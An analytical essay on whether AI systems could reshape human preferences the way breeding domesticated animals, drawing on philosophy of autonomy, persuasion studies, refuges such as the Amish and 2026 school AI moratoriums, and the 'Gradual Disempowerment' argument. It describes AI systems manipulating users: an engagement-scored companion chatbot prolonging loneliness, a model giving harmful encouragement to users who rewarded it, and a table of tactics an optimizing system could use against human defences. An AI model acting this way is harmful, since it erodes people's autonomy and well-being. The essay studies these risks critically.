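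In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization. He notes that AI systems could also exert power by shaping human preferences and beliefs. People might then keep all their votes but have little independent say in what they vote for.

Future people cannot consent to the traits they are given. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child can exercise them, so parents wrong a child if they close off too many of the lives the child could later choose. But no upbringing can leave every life open, and parents partly shape the adult who will do the choosing. Feinberg replies that children contribute to their own development from early on, because parents have to work with inclinations the child already has. A creature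 bred to have certain inclinations cannot contribute in this way, because its breeders chose the inclinations it starts with.

Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that someone whose parents selected her genes for a purpose cannot reject their choice the way a teenager can reject her parents' teaching, and may find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life. He allows genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because the parents can reasonably presume the child would agree.

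The philosopher John Martin Fischer's view of Ernie suggests a reply. In a passage that Mele quotes, Fischer imagines parents who conceive a child at a precise moment because they believe this will make him act in a certain way 30 years later. Fischer thinks their intentions have no bearing on whether the child is responsible. If he is right, someone else's plan for a person does not by itself prevent that person from being the author of their actions. Mele invites readers to compare these parents with parents who know enough to guarantee the result. Real parents who select embryos would have far less power than parents who could guarantee it, but breeders who controlled a population for hundreds of generations would have much more than any parent.

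Without the breeding, this creature would never have existed, so it cannot complain that the breeders made it worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Some argue that creating someone unable to question a role chosen for them can wrong them without making them worse off. Others think that nobody is wronged if the life is worth living. The problem does not arise for children who already exist, so it does not excuse a company whose feed reshapes them.

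### A working test

No single account handles all four cases well, but together they suggest what to ask about a change of preference:

- Could the person learn what caused the change, including what the system was rewarded for, and still keep the preference?
- Did the change come about through their own experience and judgement, without deception or pressure that disabled them?
- Could they have slowed, stopped or redirected it, and could they still go back at a bearable cost?
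- Does anyone with the power to steer such changes have to answer to the people affected?

The more clearly the answers to these questions are yes, the more the change is the person's own. An irreversible change can still be the person's own if they knowingly accepted that it could not be undone, as most new parents do. For children and people not yet born, the test is whether they will later be able to ask these questions and act on the answers.

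The pupil could not leave school, but she learned to argue with the people shaping her. The servant's master answers to nobody. The viewer's case depends on facts the company could find out, such as whether shame kept her watching. The bred creature may know its whole history, but it cannot easily come to want anything else, and its breeders never had to answer to it or its ancestors.

Frankfurt would reject most of this as a test of acting freely, because he thinks the willing addict acts freely despite being unable to stop. Christman could accept the questions about knowledge and judgement but object to the others, since a person might autonomously choose to submit to someone who answers to nobody. For Pettit, accountability matters most, whatever the history of the preference. Oshana might find the test too weak, because a servant with an accountable master could pass it while spending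 his life under orders. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure would use these questions only where asking them makes people happier.

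## Features of people that resist reshaping

If AI systems cannot change people much, it matters less whether a change of preference is a person's own. Domestication suggests what might make people hard to change. Hens grew calmer but kept their drive to dust-bathe, teosinte changed more easily in some directions than in others, and fox pups bonded with people mainly in their first weeks. Psychologists have studied human counterparts to all three, though rarely with AI in mind.

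### Needs that persist

According to self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the sense of acting willingly), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (closeness to other people). If the theory is right, an AI-mediated environment might change how readily people seek company, but people without company would still suffer, much as hens kept on bare wire suffer without dust to bathe in.

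Nobody has tested whether a need disappears under generations of steady pressure, so the closest evidence comes from comparing cultures, some of which have long valued independence more than others. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* pooled 36 samples totaling 12,906 participants from the United States and East Asia. Autonomy and well-being correlated at 0.46, with no significant difference between the two regions. Among young people, Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) found a stronger link with well-being in more collectivistic countries, the opposite of what one would expect if autonomy were only a Western ideal. The link with ill-being, however, was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe. *Basic psychological needs satisfaction* tested a questionnaire about the three needs on 76,597 people in 32 countries. The questionnaire's structure held at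 least partly in every country, which makes it less likely that such comparisons only reflect how people read the questions.

Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, point out that the theory's supporters define the needs as necessary for people to flourish, which is a stronger claim than that the needs correlate with well-being. To test it, researchers would have to look for people who flourish without autonomy. A correlation of 0.46 between autonomy and well-being leaves room for many such people, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in well-being. Shaw (2024), in *A cautionary tale*, argues that the needs vary in importance from person to person and warns against relying on this theory alone. The evidence therefore suggests that the link between autonomy and well-being holds across very different cultures, but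 it does not show that everyone has the needs to the same degree.

A lasting need gives people a lasting reason to leave an environment that frustrates it, but it also gives companies something to sell. Suppose a companion chatbot is scored on return visits. It would score best by easing a user's loneliness for the evening without helping the user make friends, since friends would leave less time for the chatbot. The user would keep returning because their need for company would be as strong as ever. This argument is about incentives, and whether real companion products relieve or prolong loneliness is an empirical question.

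Experiments show that social drives make people easier to influence. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to persuade people while a second AI joined them as a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded first, and more still if they'd had an icebreaker chat with it beforehand. When it resisted, their attitudes to eating habits changed less than when there was no second AI. The drive to go along with others can thus help or hinder the persuader. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking AI avatars, cites research in which humanlike cues made people more compliant by making them feel that someone else was present.

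### How firmly personality and values stay put

Psychologists measure trait stability in two ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, so it is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position. Mean-level change is the shift in the average score. If a system made everyone half a standard deviation less conscientious, rank-order stability would still be 1.

*Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) summarizes earlier estimates for personality. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracks values, such as security or concern for others, in 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020.

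| Measure and group | Interval | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, early childhood | 7 years | 0.3 |
| Personality, early adulthood | 7 years | 0.6 |
| Personality, later adulthood | 7 years | 0.7 |
| Values, Dutch Millennials | 12 years | 0.34 |
| Values, Dutch baby boomers | 12 years | 0.47 |

The rise in later adulthood is doubtful, because a newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), found little increase after age 25.

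Measurement error is probably much of the reason the Dutch figures look low. Across the whole sample, the correlation was 0.53 after one year and still 0.44 after twelve. If people's values hardly changed in the first year, the one-year correlation is below 1 almost entirely because of measurement error, and correcting for that error raises the twelve-year correlation to 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.83.

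Average trait levels also change, though slowly. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) changed by about 0.02 standard deviations a year on average, roughly as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem. Americans asked to guess had rated these traits among the most stable of 25 characteristics. The yearly figure counts both rises and falls as change, so random error inflates it. The net changes between ages 15 and 90 are more reliable. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, and conscientiousness rose by 0.48.

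Genes account for some of the differences between people. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of twin studies of values, reports significant heritability estimates from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Heritability is a poor guide to whether a new environment could change everyone. Height is highly heritable, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller.

Twin studies help explain why adults' personalities are stable. Briley and Tucker-Drob combined 24 such studies, with 21,057 pairs of siblings. The genetic contribution to stability was about the same at every age, while the environmental contribution grew from almost nothing in early childhood to a moderate amount in adulthood. Adults' personalities therefore seem to stay stable partly because their surroundings are stable. People also choose surroundings that suit them. In *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development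 in Middle and Late Adulthood*, Beam and Sharp (2024) found that among Swedish twins, such choices mostly preserved their existing traits.

An AI system that chooses what people see and whom they meet makes some of the choices they would otherwise make themselves. A feed that matches their existing tastes could make them even more stable, but one that scores better by changing those tastes would remove one of the things that had kept them stable.

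### What deliberate efforts can shift

Personality can change much faster when somebody tries to change it. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) covered 207 studies, most of them of clinical treatment. Traits shifted by 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. At the average pace in the long-running surveys, a change that large would take 15 to 20 years. Emotional stability changed most, and the gains lasted after treatment ended.

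Some of this is probably recovery from a bad spell, since people tend to seek therapy when they feel worst. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* notes that change is mostly in the first weeks and then levels off, which fits that explanation. But the review found similar gains in true experiments and in nonclinical programmes.

*Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 1,523 adults each chose a trait to change and a chatbot app coached them twice a day for three months. Participants reported larger changes in the chosen trait than people still waiting to start. Friends, relatives and partners noticed smaller changes in participants who wanted more of a trait, and none in those who wanted less. The comparison group waited only one month and knew it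 was not yet getting any coaching. Many users also dropped out, with 43 per cent never filling in a weekly questionnaire. *Volitional Personality Development* calls for trials in which the comparison group gets a different active programme, which would show how much of the effect comes from expecting to change.

Everyone in that trial wanted to change, so its results are better evidence about self-directed change than about pressure from a feed. But they suggest that a system could change people's personalities fairly quickly if it first got them to want the change, as the video feed did with the viewer who took up bodybuilding.

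Experiments have changed people's values, though mostly for a short time. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reviewed 25 experiments. In one, a half-hour programme of reading and writing about kindness raised concern for others by 0.43 standard deviations four weeks later. In another, researchers showed people an invented ranking of what their peers valued. After reading and writing about the top value, people rated it as more important and the opposing values as less important. This resembles a correlated response, so a feed promoting status might weaken concern for others without targeting it. A feed can also give a false picture of what other people value through whose posts it shows.

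A stable personality would not prevent such changes or changes in political opinion. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports stability coefficients of 0.73 to 0.80 for adult personality traits but finds that political attitudes develop separately from them.

### Whether childhood is the weak point

If children formed their values in a period as short as the one in which fox pups bond most easily with people, an AI-mediated childhood could set those values for life.

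Although children are less settled than adults, research finds that they have value priorities well before adolescence. One such study, *Values in Middle Childhood* by Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, examined 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Children's priorities become steadier as they grow.

But traits that change easily may not stay changed. In Briley and Tucker-Drob's analysis, the environment added almost nothing to the stability of personality in early childhood. When circumstances make a child unusually bold at three, for example, the effect usually seems to disappear as new experiences replace it. However, twin studies count measurement error as environment, which makes environmental effects look less lasting than they are. They also compare children within one society, so they would miss an influence that reached every child equally, as a very widely used AI system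 might.

The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people form their values by early adulthood and keep them afterwards. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with German peace activists followed for 18 years and a representative sample of Germans followed for 26. Values kept changing until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. In the Netherlands, too, the youngest generation changed most. For all ages combined, the most stable value was self-direction, the importance people attach to thinking and choosing for themselves. Among Millennials it was one of the least stable, although on average it became more important to them.

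According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, these are the only earlier studies to take a true lifespan approach to adult values. Both come from prosperous countries in north-western Europe, so the age at which values settle could differ elsewhere.

School programmes give an idea of how much planned influence can change young people. *Components Related to Long-Term Effects in the Intra- and Interpersonal Domains* combined studies of programmes given to all pupils, whether or not they had problems. At follow-up, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations on outcomes such as self-esteem and 0.16 on outcomes such as aggression. For most outcomes, the effects were no smaller in studies with a longer follow-up. These programmes take up little of a child's time. An AI system that a child uses every day could have more influence, or just as little if it didn't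 push the child in a consistent direction.

The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about influence throughout youth than during a short window in early childhood. An app that a child uses for a year at age four may have little lasting effect, but a system that stays with the same child until twenty would keep influencing them, including when their values begin to settle. The child would also have no earlier habits to go back to. Today's chatbots are too new for anyone to have tracked a child who used them from infancy to adulthood.

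### Warnings, reactance and fading

People, unlike animals being selectively bred, can find out what a system is optimized to do. Whether this helps seems to depend on the kind of warning they get. General warnings did little in the experiments on autocomplete and conspiracy theories. But *Whale You Go Green?* cites a study in which people rarely spotted manipulative turns in a conversation, and a warning at the moment of manipulation made them less likely to comply. A warning of this kind shows people which sentence to distrust. However, someone has to detect the manipulation first, and the company running the chatbot may have little reason to do so.

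Another option is to challenge people's values mildly in advance, which can inoculate them against later challenges by leading them to work out why they hold those values. Many people have never had to defend values that everyone around them shares, such as helpfulness, so they have few arguments ready when someone questions them. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes experiments based on this idea, in which asking people to analyse their reasons for a value could change how important they thought it was. Reflection can therefore unsettle a value before strengthening it, and a chatbot that asks probing questions could have either effect.

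Reactance is the urge to resist pressure that seems to threaten one's freedom. If it were strong, open persuasion should often backfire. In the British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders. Conversation may weaken resistance because a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found AI conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI.

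People also cannot react against pressure they do not notice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative, with one chatbot that tried to change their judgement and another that did not. The participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which is only indirect evidence that they had not noticed the attempt.

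Two weeks later, participants' judgements had still not returned to their original levels. On a nine-point scale, ratings that the chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 afterwards, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Because the chatbot argued high ratings down and low ones up, these changes could partly reflect the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people rate again. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled this out, but the study should be repeated because it had only 53 participants, most of them young.

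Most measured persuasion fades faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which American Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. Their warmth towards Republicans rose, but a week later most of the gain had faded and about 0.15 standard deviations remained.

In contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found an effect that had not faded after two weeks. An AI led some of the study's 400 participants through a reflective conversation, which raised their intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect may have persisted because people keep a change longer when they do the thinking themselves. Two weeks is too short to be sure that it lasts,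 and greater humility could make people easier to persuade as well as easier to correct.

Resisting an argument may also fail to protect people's behaviour, since someone who carefully checks every fact could still be persuaded to sign a petition. In one study reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the kinds of conversation that people said taught them more also tended to change their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but not their behaviour (−0.16). The strategy that relied on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition.

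### Differences between people

Variation among people gives selection something to act on, but it can also help them resist reshaping. If a feed changes the habits of only some users, the others keep the old habits and can teach them to people who want them back.

An average can hide very uneven change. For example, the average shift of 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks of covert argument could have come from about one person in thirty moving by a full standard deviation while nobody else moved. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of people, and a few had almost reversed their order. Measurement error must explain some of these low correlations, because nine ratings from one person are a noisy measure.

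Some groups are harder to persuade than others, but researchers have not yet found one that clearly resists AI's advantage over human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by politics, personality and other characteristics, and AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. Its lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Strong convictions do not reliably protect people either, since the change remaining a week after the cross-party chats was largest among the most extreme partisans.

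Differences between people protect them best against a system that treats everyone alike. A system that tailors its approach can learn from those differences, and could persuade one person with facts, another with apparent consensus and a third with flattery. The model trained on simulated approval also adapted to its users, giving harmful encouragement only to the few who rewarded it. *Whale You Go Green?* cites evidence that messages tailored to a person's psychology can outperform generic ones. The advantage of tailoring depends on how much the system knows about each person and how often it can try something new.

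### Which features would hold

| Feature | Effect on an optimizing system | How the system could overcome or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological needs | Resist removal, but offer a dependable handle | Satisfy a need just enough to keep people coming back |
| Adult personality and values | Delay | Change the surroundings that keep them stable, or get people to want the change |
| Openness in youth | Offers a handle | Stay present until values settle |
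| Warnings at the moment of manipulation | Resist in part | Switch to a tactic the warning does not cover |
| Values people have learned to defend | Probably resist | Approach them through behaviour instead of argument |
| Fading of persuasion | Delays | Repeat the pressure before it wears off |
| Differences between people | Resist uniform pressure, but offer a handle to a tailored system | Find what works on each person |

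Of the features in the table, needs resist reshaping the most, but they do more to keep people able to feel dissatisfied than to preserve their existing preferences. Most of the other defences depend on something outside the person. Adult traits stay stable partly because people's jobs and friendships stay stable, the effects of persuasion fade when people get time away from the persuader, and a timely warning has to come from someone independent enough to give it.

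## Institutions and niches that resist reshaping

People rely on institutions for many of their defences against reshaping, so a system that reshaped those institutions would also weaken the people. Animal populations have also kept or lost traits because of external factors, such as which neighbours they bred with and what grew in the next field.

### Pigs and wild boar

Domestic pigs came to Europe from the Near East with early farmers about 8,500 years ago. *Ancient pigs reveal a near-complete genomic turnover following their introduction to Europe* (Frantz, Haile and colleagues, 2019) found that almost all of the pigs' Near Eastern ancestry then disappeared over some 3,000 years because the herds interbred with local wild boar. That ancestry now makes up 0 to 4 per cent of the genomes of European domestic pigs.

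If a pig generation lasts three years and one parent in 300 was a wild boar, that alone would have been enough to reduce the pigs' Near Eastern ancestry to about 4 per cent in 3,000 years.

Yet the pigs stayed smaller than wild boar, and most kept a variant for black coats that is almost absent in the wild. Interbreeding mostly replaced DNA that the farmers did not select for. Selection can explain why the domestic traits lasted. If farmers' choices gave a variant a 1 per cent advantage, the same small share of wild parents would never remove it, and the variant would settle at about two thirds of the herd's copies of the gene.

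Friends and books from outside an AI-mediated environment might work the same way. They could easily restore habits that a feed neither rewards nor penalizes, but habits that the feed penalizes would need a larger, continuing inflow. In the earlier news-reader example, a small return flow preserved full reading, but only among a minority.

Isolation has the opposite effect. Near Eastern maternal lineages lasted longest on islands such as Corsica and Sardinia, where fewer outside animals arrived. An isolated population can preserve an old variant, but if it loses that variant, it has no other population to regain it from.

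### Refuges beside insect-resistant crops

Some cotton and maize plants produce insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Resistant insects survive on these plants and breed, so resistance spreads. To slow this, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires refuges, usually plots of ordinary plants where susceptible insects can live and mate with resistant ones. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* sets the size of planted refuges at 5 to 50 per cent, depending on region and crop type. The agency aims to delay resistance and warns that preventing it entirely may be impossible.

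A refuge can work even after resistance has become common. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports on a moth pest followed for 15 years in northern China. One resistance mutation rose from 0.1 per cent of gene copies in 2006 to 10 per cent in 2016. It should then have spread rapidly, because a single copy gives a moth considerable protection, but it was still at 10 per cent in 2020.

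Over the same period, the refuge of ordinary crops on which the moth can feed had grown from an effective 66 per cent of its habitat up to 2015 to 85 per cent afterwards. In a simulation without a refuge, the mutation passed 75 per cent within a year. With the actual refuges, the simulation predicted 13 per cent in 2020, close to the real figure. This is good evidence that the refuges were enough to explain the halt, although nobody assigned them at random.

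The refuge spared susceptible moths and also selected against resistance, because moths with two copies of the mutation did worse on ordinary plants. By analogy, a place where unaided skills still bring some reward would preserve them better than one that merely lacks AI.

Chinese farmers grew less cotton because labour costs had risen and cotton prices had fallen, not because they had planned this result. Refuges that depend on farmers' cooperation often fail. A grower bears the whole cost of a refuge but shares the benefit with neighbours. DTN's *How to Save Bt* (2020) reports industry surveys in which 11 to 46 per cent of US maize growers had not planted the separate refuges they were required to plant.

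Seed companies can avoid this problem by mixing ordinary seed into the bag. *Recent progress on the interaction between insects and Bacillus thuringiensis crops* reports that farmers in China's Yangtze valley did something similar by accident. They planted cheap second-generation hybrid cotton, a quarter of which produces no toxin, and resistance in another pest, the pink bollworm, fell between 2011 and 2015.

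How well a refuge works also depends on the surrounding fields. Maize could shelter the moths in China because farmers there grew no Bt maize. In the United States, Bt varieties covered more than 75 per cent of both maize and cotton, and many populations of a related moth became resistant. Similarly, a school without AI protects pupils less if they use the same AI system at home, at work and with friends.

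### Grain states and the people beyond them

Some populations can leave the human niche altogether. Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that free-living pigs cause $800 million of damage a year in the United States, despite intensive efforts to cull them. But leaving does not undo every change. Some feral pigs in Australia, whose ancestors escaped up to two centuries ago, have grown larger bodies but still have the small teeth of domestic pigs.

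For people, the nearest equivalent has often been living beyond the reach of a state. The political scientist James C. Scott included humans among the domesticated in two Harvard lectures, *Four Domestications* (Scott, 2011), which grew into his book *Against the Grain* (2017). *James Scott on the earliest states* (Understanding Society, 2018) describes the book's origins.

Scott's argument starts with how easily different crops can be taxed. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see the crop, measure it and take a share. Cassava can stay in the ground for a year or more, and a collector has to dig it up. People who also fished, herded or gathered wild food were even harder to tax.

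Settled villages and farming existed for thousands of years before the first states, so growing grain did not by itself make people subjects. Early states needed workers, and in Scott's account they relied heavily on captives and forced labour. Many subjects fled to escape taxes, disease or war.

Scott had made a related argument about the highlands of Southeast Asia, which he calls Zomia, in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). A review in Connections quotes his description of the region as 2.5 million square kilometres with about 100 million people from minority groups. *Zomia, Land Without State* (Delalande, 2013) summarizes his view that it was a refuge for two thousand years.

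In Scott's account, hill peoples evaded states partly by moving. They cleared a plot, farmed it for a few seasons and moved on, so a returning official might find nobody there. Because they grew many crops that ripened at different times, soldiers could not starve them by burning one harvest. They were also what Scott calls "illegible", meaning that officials could not easily count or classify them. A group with flexible family histories and few written records could change its allegiance or identity when a state tried to claim it.

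Historians have questioned how much of this was deliberate. Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010) discusses the historian Victor Lieberman, who credits Scott with bringing hill peoples into the region's main history but seriously criticizes the book on several points. Critics often complain that Scott relies too little on sources in local languages. They also commonly object that shifting cultivation suits steep, thinly populated land whether or not there is a state to escape. If so, Scott may have mistaken a useful side effect for a purpose, as people did with the large grains of early cereals. New Mandala's *Review of Art of Not Being Governed* (2010) considers the book valuable mainly for the questions it raises.

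Some hill groups raided their neighbours and kept slaves, so hill societies were not always egalitarian. Hill groups also traded with the lowlands for goods such as salt and metal. Still, a way of life can make people hard to govern even if they adopted it for other reasons.

Scott limited his argument to the period before about 1950, after which roads, aircraft and telephones brought most of the hills within reach. AI could reduce illegibility further, because a system can infer a person's habits from phone records or satellite images without anyone filling in a form. Distance and illegibility are therefore unlikely to protect many people now.

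### The Amish and the telephone

The Amish are a Christian group of more than 400,000 people, almost all in North America. They live close to the modern world but limit its influence, and they judge a technology largely by what it would do to the community.

Each church district has roughly 20 to 40 families and its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules about matters such as clothing and tools. Often a few members start using something new before any rule covers it. Church leaders may tolerate it for a time, watch its effects and discuss it with leaders of nearby districts. Twice a year, before communion, the members meet to review the Ordnung and say whether they accept it. If they seriously disagree, the district can postpone communion until they settle the dispute.

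Amish communities often limit how people use a device. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the Amish rejected telephones in the home early in the twentieth century but later allowed shared ones in small outbuildings. A farmer could then call a vet, but calls would not interrupt meals or replace visits. Many Amish districts also let members ride in cars but not own them.

This procedure addresses problems that individual choice cannot, such as the loss of long articles when each reader switches to headlines. An Amish district asks what will happen if everybody adopts a new habit, and it can refuse the habit even if each member would enjoy it.

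About 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults, according to the sociologist Donald Kraybill and colleagues, and stricter groups tend to keep more of their children than permissive ones. Large families also help make up for those who leave. If couples have six children on average, a community could lose two thirds of those children and still replace itself.

High retention among the Amish may reflect contentment, the difficulty of leaving, or both. Baptized members who leave can be shunned, and relatives may refuse to do business with them or eat at the same table. People who leave before baptism usually avoid this, but Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade, at about 14, which makes many outside jobs hard to get.

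In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court upheld the parents' right to end schooling at that point. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should have considered what the children wanted. Feinberg later discussed the case in his essay on the child's right to an open future. Young Amish people choose baptism for themselves, usually in their late teens or early twenties, but their upbringing has prepared them for one kind of life much better than for others. The community's power over its own development therefore comes partly at the expense of its members' power over theirs. Women, for instance, can vote on church matters but cannot become ministers.

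### A year without chatbots at school

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States used policy to create a refuge from generative AI, which produces new text or images on request. New York City began a one-year moratorium for pupils up to eighth grade, affecting nearly 600,000 children according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). On the same day, Los Angeles announced a year-long moratorium for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

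New York's stated reasons are that children need to build relationships with teachers and work through hard problems themselves. High schools can still teach pupils about AI and try five approved tools under supervision. One of them, which supports close reading, is limited to 15 minutes a week. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* adds exceptions for pupils who need assistive technology and lets teachers use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work. A coalition of pupils, parents, staff and outside experts will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

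The Los Angeles school district relies more on technical barriers. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software now blocks generative AI tools on the district's student laptops and tablets.

Both districts had already blocked ChatGPT once, soon after its release in late 2022, but within nine months both were moving towards a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The new limits have more organized support. In March 2026, New York proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about pupils' AI use to individual teachers, but dropped the draft after parents protested. Similar pressure from parents may make the new limits harder to reverse.

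Keeping AI out of schools is difficult even with support. Klein (2026) notes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Google Search now shows AI summaries by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with them, but students can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the page. AI also reaches students through staff. In *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026), students complain about AI-made quizzes and slides, and about a large AI-generated poster of one school's hawk mascot.

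School is also a refuge for only part of a child's life. If a pupil spends six and a half hours at school on 180 days a year and is awake for 15 hours a day, school takes up about a fifth of their waking time. That may be enough to keep some practices going, such as writing an essay without help, especially if teachers reward them, but it is unlikely to undo what happens during the rest of the child's waking time.

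Supporters of AI education argue that a ban deprives children of skills they will need, and that school is the safest place to learn them, as Gould reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026). This objection is reasonable for older pupils, and New York's exceptions partly address it. It is weaker for young children, who have years to learn these skills and will probably find that the tools have changed by the time they leave school. The moratorium would be more useful if the city compared its pupils with similar ones elsewhere, because it has no group in the younger grades that is exempt from the ban.

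### When institutions stop needing people

Schools, churches and governments have so far needed people to run them and pay for them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need has protected human interests, and that AI could remove the need.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
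2. People steer them openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful to people, AI pursues the reward more effectively.
5. Loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
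6. People could end up unable to affect what happens to them, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Companies produce mostly what people want because people have wages to spend. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and so would people's power as customers. A company that kept close human oversight would also risk losing business to faster rivals. Employers and workers might invest less in human skills if they expected AI to take over most work, which would make those skills easier to replace.

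A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. In culture, machines could replace people as artists and companions, and AI could give governments more influence over what citizens believe. These changes could happen without any AI seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to stop this reshaping even if they notice it, because the usual remedies depend on one another. For example, voters could tax AI companies to support human workers, but the companies could spend some of their profits on influencing voters and officials. This would make resistance difficult, but it doesn't mean resistance would fail. New York's parents changed the policy of a very large institution within months, although they, unlike a company that gives up automation, had little to lose financially.

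Another objection is that institutions already serve many people who do no paid work, such as children and pensioners. Laws and habits can also outlast the need that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one as its oil revenue grew. But children and pensioners have working relatives and fellow citizens who support them, and Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and taxpayers. No country has yet tested what happens when almost nobody's work is needed.

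Scott's history raises a different problem for the second step, because early grain states badly needed labour and often got it by force. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need, by striking, voting or leaving. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things while depending on people. They reply that such institutions eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove even this limit.

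People might also keep their income by owning shares in AI companies or receiving payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this and call the result relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less influence over the economy. Whether that is a serious loss depends on how much self-determination matters apart from comfort, and premise 6 of the domestication argument depends on the same question.

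Finally, AI systems that reliably did what people wanted could help people defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because even if each system does what its owner wants, competition can push all the owners to stop relying on people. They seem right that obedient systems would not remove the competition, but such systems could also help people notice a shared problem and agree on a response. The outcome would therefore depend partly on who had access to them.

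The argument is a forecast about AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and it is much weaker if only people can fill some important roles. If the forecast is right, a state with no use for people's labour might leave a small, remote community alone, but it could still want the community's land or energy, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for both.

### What the lasting cases have in common

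The hill peoples and the Amish kept distinct ways of life for centuries. The school limits are only a few months old, but comparing them with the older cases shows what they lack.

| Feature | Hill peoples | Amish | City schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of livelihood | Varied crops, wild food and trade | Farms, small firms and mutual aid | Public money |
| Control of upbringing | Nearly complete | Home, church and mostly Amish schools | About a fifth of waking hours |
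| Rules for adopting technology | No common procedure | Review twice a year | One-year moratorium and review of software |
| Outside influences | Rival states and traders | Neighbours, customers and other districts | Parents, unions and software companies |

A group that supports itself can refuse outside demands. Hill farmers who could feed themselves did not have to accept a lowland ruler's terms, whereas a school district may have to follow whoever controls its budget. The Amish are less self-sufficient than they look. Farmland has become so expensive that many now work in shops and small factories, which need outside customers. If those customers lost their wages, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the Amish would lose much of their income too.

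Rules that delay adoption let a group see what a technology does to others first. Members also wait longer for the benefits, and a company that waited as long might lose its market. AI products change so often that a review of each version would always be out of date. A rule about a kind of use, such as a ban on chatbots during lessons, would stay relevant for longer.

Outside influences help most when they are independent of the pressure they counteract and of one another. Wild boar brought new variants into pig herds because farmers had not bred the boar. Crossing two herds bred for the same traits would have added less variation. Likewise, if someone consults a teacher, a newspaper and a friend who all get their answers from the same AI model, the three amount to roughly one influence.

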